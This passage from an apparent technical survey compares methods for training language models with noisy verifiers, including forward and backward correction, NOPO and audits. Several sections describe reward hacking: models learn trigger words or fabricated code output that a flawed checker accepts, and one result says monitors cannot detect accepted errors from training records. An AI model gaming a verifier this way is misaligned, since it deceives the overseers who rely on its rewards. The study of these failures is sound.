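Forward correction had the best average for all four models, 1.4 to 2.4 points above plain rule-based rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, over 80% of the gain came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with only 30 questions a year. The model scored slightly lower on MATH-500 and Minerva Math with forward correction than without it. Its average rate of getting at least one of eight attempts right was 42.4% with forward correction and 42.6% without.

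Rechecking alone lowered the average for three of the four models, although it is meant to recover correct answers that were wrongly rejected. In the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run, TinyV overturned the verdicts on only about 1.9% of responses, yet the average fell by 1.5 points. TinyV may have approved wrong answers, or two training runs may differ by that much by chance.

The paper is also unclear about which rewards the model was trained on in the forward-correction runs. In one part of the paper, the rechecks are used only to estimate ρ1, but in another they also restore rewards to answers whose verdicts were overturned. If they restored rewards, the estimated ρ1 no longer describes the rewards the model received.

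The team also compared forward correction with a stronger rule-based checker, Math-Verify, which they used for the rechecks as well. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.5% with forward correction and 30.7% with Math-Verify alone.

### Results from El Mansouri and colleagues

El Mansouri and colleagues trained smaller models for ten passes through the data, with five responses per question. The next table gives the models' percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training with Dr. GRPO and synthetic noise.

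| ρ0, ρ1 | J | Qwen3-0.6B, raw | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, raw | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction also raised scores by 0.5 to 6.7 points in all six tests on MATH, a set of competition problems. The models in these tests had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

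They then replaced the synthetic noise with real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from labelled answers. On GSM8K, the gains were 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B with either reward model, and 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions and rejected 23% of correct ones, so J was about 0.24. Accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama-3.2-1B.

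The correction improved accuracy in all 22 of these comparisons. This is very unlikely to be chance if the runs are independent, but they may not be, because they all use the same fixed seed. Some gains are also surprisingly large. At J = 0.7, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 11 points, even though, apart from any effect on step size, it is equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.007.

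The corrected Llama model also beat the one trained on clean rewards at the three lightest noise levels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. However, if the error rates are right, corrected and clean training produce the same update on average, so the advantage must come from the extra noise or from chance.

A smaller set of GRPO runs gives a rough estimate of how much results vary by chance. Some of these runs use surrogate rewards with ordinary normalisation, which should match uncorrected training because the normalisation cancels the correction.

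| Reward for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K | No correction | Surrogates, ordinary normalisation | Surrogates, estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic noise, ρ0 = 0.2, ρ1 = 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

With the Llama-based reward model, the first two columns differ by 3.7 points. This drop more likely reflects variation between equivalent runs, because the paper's algebra implies that the two runs make the same updates. El Mansouri and colleagues instead interpret it as evidence that surrogates also need the adjusted standard deviation. The full correction's gains over uncorrected GRPO in this table, 2.2 to 2.8 points, are smaller than the 3.7-point difference.

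In 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B, the correction raised scores by 2 to 8 points in all nine comparisons with loose or no clipping. With the tightest clipping, it raised scores by about 1 point at the two lighter noise levels and lowered them by 1 point at the heaviest. This would be consistent with the correction working by making updates larger, because tight clipping limits how far the model can move, although AdamW should already cancel most of the difference in update size.

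### Does noise lower the final accuracy or only slow learning?

The case for correction is weaker if an uncorrected model eventually reaches the same accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* by Rad and colleagues predicts that it does when J is positive. In their simplest model of GRPO, the share p of wrong answers to a prompt changes over time at the rate

−η × (J / σ̃) × p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The other factors are never negative, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common, and its size affects only the speed. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training on clean rewards.

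Their coding experiment fits this prediction fairly well. If we assume that the model starts with 12.8% accuracy on every problem and writes answers in groups of eight, we can calculate the average first update from the error rates and compare it with how much each run improved in 1,410 updates. Both are shown as a share of the clean run's value.

| J | ρ0, ρ1 | Predicted first update | Measured improvement |
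|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2, 0.1 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.7 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.7, 0 | 27% | 23% |

The calculation is crude because real problems vary in difficulty, but it predicts the right order. It also suggests why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. When most answers are wrong, false positives add more variance to the rewards, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how quickly errors disappear late in training. But their model predicts faster late progress without false negatives, whereas the run without false negatives did worse.

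El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy, but they assume a KL penalty. The formula above has none, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The predicted loss is tiny with the penalties used in practice. Even at J = 0.1, with El Mansouri and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01, the best policy for the plain objective would raise a model's accuracy from 20% to above 99.9%. The theorem therefore can't explain why Qwen3-0.6B scored 48.4% instead of 74.3% at that noise level. Slower learning and noisier updates within ten passes are more likely causes.

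Both theories assume the model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. They predict accuracy on the training prompts, but the experiments measure accuracy on new prompts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models can tolerate a lot of noise without any correction. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using GRPO with 16 responses per group and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they flipped all the test results for a group with some probability. Runs without flips scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Scores dropped by less than 1 point at flip rates up to 20% and by about 2 points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the average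 peak score fell to 0.82, from 0.90 with clean rewards.

Flipping all the rewards in a group together is a mild form of noise for GRPO. It reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so at flip rate p the average advantage is exactly 1 − 2p times the clean one. Flipping each response's reward separately also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the update further. For rewards of 0 and 1, a 10% flip rate and a model that is right 90% of the time, the average update is 0.80 times the clean one with whole-group flips and 0.62 times with separate flips.

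Plesner and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction. At a flip rate of 10%, the peak score was 0.891 when they flipped whole groups and 0.864 when they flipped single responses, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The 3.6-point loss from flipping single responses is close to the 3.2 points that Qwen3-0.6B lost at J = 0.8 in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiment, which also flipped single responses.

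Training length also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained for 260 steps, in which their models saw each problem about 33 times, with new errors each time, so a slower run had time to catch up. Rad and colleagues made two passes through their data, and Cai and colleagues made one.

A formatting penalty also makes the noise look less harmful. Plesner and colleagues gave responses without a proper code block a reward of −0.25 and never corrupted this penalty. Even at a flip rate of 50%, where the test results carry no information, the average peak score rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60. Some of the improvement at lower noise levels may therefore come from learning the format. Plesner and colleagues didn't test any correction, so their results can't show whether one would have recovered the performance still lost to noise.

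They then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. If the judge's error rates are fixed and J is positive, the score and the rewards should rise together, so the smaller judge's error rates probably changed as the model learned.

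## What happens when errors do not follow fixed flip rates?

A correction based on average error rates removes only the average error. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers more often than others, training on surrogate rewards still favours the ones it accepts more often, and the error rates change as the model writes more of them. Cai and colleagues tested their corrections on a mild version of this problem and reported large gains. Another team found that forward correction didn't help when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the model can learn to trigger.

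### How real verifiers break the assumption

Error rates depend on how the model writes its answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used maths verifiers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of one software library disagreed on half of them.

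Error rates also vary with the subject and difficulty of the problem. On average, rule-based verifiers accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. One verifier that works without an answer key rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

False positives also follow patterns. One rule-based verifier accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Single symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate of the language-model judge Llama-3-70B to 80.6%.

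Errors within a group of responses tend to be correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from real sampling and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula for clustered samples, eight such errors carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). A designer who estimates error rates by labelling eight responses per question may therefore need nearly five times as many labels as the earlier formulas suggest. Gupta and Joshi caution that the difficulty of the shared prompt may explain part of the correlation.

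### The bias that remains

Let G be the direction in which a policy-gradient update moves the model's parameters to make a response more likely. The update is the reward times G. Let e be the error in the surrogate reward, meaning the surrogate minus the true reward. The average update is then the clean update plus the average of e × G. Among responses with the same true reward,

average of e × G = (average of e) × (average of G) + Cov(e, G)

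If the designer has the right average rates, e averages zero among correct answers and among wrong ones, so the first term disappears. The covariance also disappears if the noise is class-conditional, because e then averages zero for every response. Otherwise the covariance remains as a bias. Cai and colleagues give the same decomposition for the weights in forward correction. They warn that the covariance may be large if superficial features of a response predict the verdict well.

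Suppose a model can write a correct answer as a fraction or a decimal. The verifier rejects 5% of correct fractions and 45% of correct decimals, and accepts 20% of wrong answers. If the model uses both formats equally often, the average rates are ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.25, so J is 0.55. In the table, the update for each response is its probability times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the overall average. This is the exact policy gradient for a model with one adjustable score per response.

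| Response | Probability | Average surrogate | Clean update | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fraction | 0.3 | 1.36 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Correct decimal | 0.3 | 0.64 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Correct answers still receive an average reward of 1, but the covariance adds 0.11 to the update for fractions and subtracts 0.11 from the update for decimals. Raw rewards produce the same pattern at 0.55 times the size, so the correction doesn't reduce the bias relative to the rest of the update.

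This bias is fairly harmless because the model just learns to write fractions, but the same bias among wrong answers can ruin training. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a tenth of its wrong answers contain a stock phrase. The verifier accepts every wrong answer with the phrase and rejects all other wrong answers, along with 20% of correct answers. Its average false positive and false negative rates are 0.1 and 0.2, the same as the example verifier's. The surrogate rewards average 1 for correct answers, −0.14 for wrong answers without the phrase and 1.29 for wrong answers with it, so the policy that maximizes them always gives a wrong answer containing the phrase.

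Updating the rates would not solve this. Once every wrong answer contains the phrase, ρ0 is 1 and J is −0.2. The formula then gives 0 for an accepted answer and 5 for a rejected one, so a wrong answer without the phrase would receive 5.

### When the model learns to trigger the error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that was perfect except for errors they had inserted in a known pattern.

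When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as with clean rewards. False positives did lasting damage. In one run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy stalled.

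In two other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word in front. When it was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage tracked how often the model used the trigger at the start, multiplied by a measure of how much the trigger raised the reward. The initial error rate did not predict the damage, and training could collapse completely even when the false-positive rate started very low. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

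A designer can't detect this kind of failure from the verdicts alone. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 35%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no monitoring program can detect accepted errors from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Their result is a narrower version of the mirror-world argument by Everitt and colleagues. So a designer can't track a rising ρ0 without some outside information about correctness.

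The error rates of natural verifiers can also drift during training. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with GRPO on programming problems, using only the few public tests that come with each problem. After training, a larger share of the accepted programs was wrong, and the tests caught a smaller share of the wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, however, wrong answers that passed the tests did not become more common.

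### Tests with wrong rates and uneven errors

Cai and colleagues ran two robustness tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In one, the sweep of wrong rates described earlier, backward correction lost accuracy when the supplied rates were too high. Forward correction, which uses only ρ1, kept nearly the same accuracy when the supplied ρ1 was up to 0.1 above or below its true value of 0.2.

This sweep tests errors in the estimated flip rates, but the noise was still class-conditional, so there was no covariance. As the earlier formulas imply, wrong rates change only the size of backward correction's average update and don't affect forward correction's. The theory therefore predicts the flat curve, which provides little evidence about errors that depend on the answer.

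The other test made the errors uneven. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format, but it rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, such as decimals or answers without the required box. A hash of the problem's source, the answer key and the response decided each flip, so the same response to a problem always got the same verdict. These are the percentages from the paper's latest version, averaged over six maths benchmarks:

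| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Uncorrected | 17.6 | 35.4 |
| Backward correction | 31.2 | 43.0 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 | 43.6 |

Gupta and Joshi quote 20.4 instead of 17.6 for uncorrected training, which doesn't match this version.

The gains are large, but removing the format bias can't explain them. Both corrections treat an accepted fraction and an accepted decimal identically, so they leave the relative bias unchanged. Uncorrected training made the model worse than no training, which is also odd because J was 0.75 for low-risk formats and 0.35 for high-risk ones, and the theory predicts slow progress, not decline, when J is positive. As with the earlier drop on ARC-Challenge, the uncorrected run may have become unstable for some other reason, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

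The test was also easy, because the only pattern the model could learn was that some formats are safer, and learning that does no harm. The hash made the false positives unpredictable, so no phrase or style could trigger them.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead of the verdicts. They took an existing set of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written and removed the 16.4% of entries that failed a recheck, mostly because the supposedly wrong answer was right. They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, with its own wrong answers as the answer key.

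With half of the labels wrong, none of five GRPO variants, including forward correction with the true noise rate, beat standard GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark at once. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

A second experiment used natural errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Plain GRPO scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels than with the corrected ones. With forward correction at a noise rate of 0.62, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, forward correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO on the original labels.

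No single pair of flip rates can correct the rewards on two questions if J is positive on one and negative on the other. This can happen when the answer key contains a mistake. Suppose the model gives the key's wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. The verifier rejects every correct answer, so ρ1 is 1. It accepts 0.4/0.7 of the wrong answers, so ρ0 is 0.57 and J is −0.57. On a correctly labelled question, J is 1. With a noise rate of 0.5, forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5 on both questions. On the mislabelled question, this makes the model more likely to repeat the key's mistake and less likely to give the correct answer.

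Wrong labels are especially harmful when they match mistakes the model already makes, because the model produces those answers easily. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". When all the labels were wrong, the model's average training reward was 149% higher than with clean labels.

Zhu and Kang state that all their maths runs used GRPO's advantage estimator, but they don't say whether they applied the correction before or after normalisation, which weakens the result as a test of forward correction. If they applied it before, normalisation would have cancelled it and the run would have been ordinary GRPO, which would fit their observation that the accuracy curves were almost indistinguishable. The argument about the sign of J doesn't depend on this order, so a correct implementation should still fail on the mislabelled questions.

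### Stronger verifiers and audits

A stronger verifier reduces the errors themselves, so the designer doesn't need to know their rates. The cost is mostly computing time, and the gains in training have been modest. Gupta and Joshi report these results:

| Change | Gain in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV rechecks rejected answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step |
| A language model backs up a rule-based verifier | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
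| xVerify, a trained verifier, replaces the rule-based Math-Verify | 0.8 points | Running a second model |

xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a checker, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to value in training. TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. Forward correction needs a second verifier too if the designer has to estimate ρ1. In Cai and colleagues' main run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it made 8,255 calls to TinyV.

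Defences against exploitable false positives take more work. One team that Gupta and Joshi cite fine-tuned a judge on phrases known to fool it. This cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found phrases that still fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker every 10 steps, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

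Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. Their method uses these labels to correct each update, making accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. It works only if the correction outweighs the verifier's pull towards the errors. In their language-model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this trend. The method needs no error rates, but someone has to supply true labels for answers that the model writes during training.

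### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make errors in only one direction. For example, a few valid tests may pass a wrong program but will never fail a correct one. Xu and colleagues designed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) for such verifiers. It makes rejected responses less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones.

The strength of the push on a rejected response depends on two things:

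- **The group.** NOPO multiplies the push by the share of the group's responses that the verifier accepted. If it accepted 4 of 16, each rejected response gets a weight of 0.25. If it accepted none, the model learns nothing from that group.
- **The original model.** The push weakens as a response becomes less likely than it was under the original model. With their settings, it halves once the response is about 59,000 times less likely, which is a small change for a text of thousands of words.

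Forward correction with ρ1 = 0 is similar, since it gives rejected responses a weight of −1 and accepted ones 0. NOPO is even closer to Dr. GRPO, because at the start of training it gives rejected responses the same weights and only leaves out the accepted half of the update. Because probabilities sum to 1, lowering the probability of rejected responses raises that of all the accepted ones, including false positives. For a prompt with acceptance rate p, NOPO's average first update points in the same direction as Dr. GRPO's and is p times as large. Any advantage must therefore come from how NOPO weights prompts, from its push against rejected responses weakening later in training, or from how the two methods behave with small samples.

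In the experiments, NOPO improved the variety of solutions more than the first attempt. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on code, logic and maths problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with NOPO. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the results for this model depended heavily on the number of attempts:

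| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

A user who wants one good answer would be much better off with GRPO here. NOPO is useful when there is another way to pick the best of many attempts, such as a complete set of tests.

NOPO also reduced the share of accepted CodeContests programs that were wrong, from 20.7% to 16.6%, whereas GRPO raised it. These changes support Xu and colleagues' argument that rates measured before training can become unreliable, although they didn't compare NOPO with backward or forward correction.

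Training on rejections alone can make the model's output increasingly random. Xu and colleagues monitored this randomness and evaluated the last checkpoint saved before it became excessive. Their main results also come from training and testing on the same problems, though the training used only the partial checks. After training on CodeContests, the model averaged 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO on three sets of code problems it had not trained on.

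The method needs a verifier that catches many failures. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model checked its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points below it with the larger one.

NOPO also depends on the rejections being right, but rule-based maths verifiers often reject correct responses. In the audit of 226,000 rejected responses described earlier, 38.5% were correct. NOPO would make such responses less likely whenever the verifier had accepted another response in the same group.
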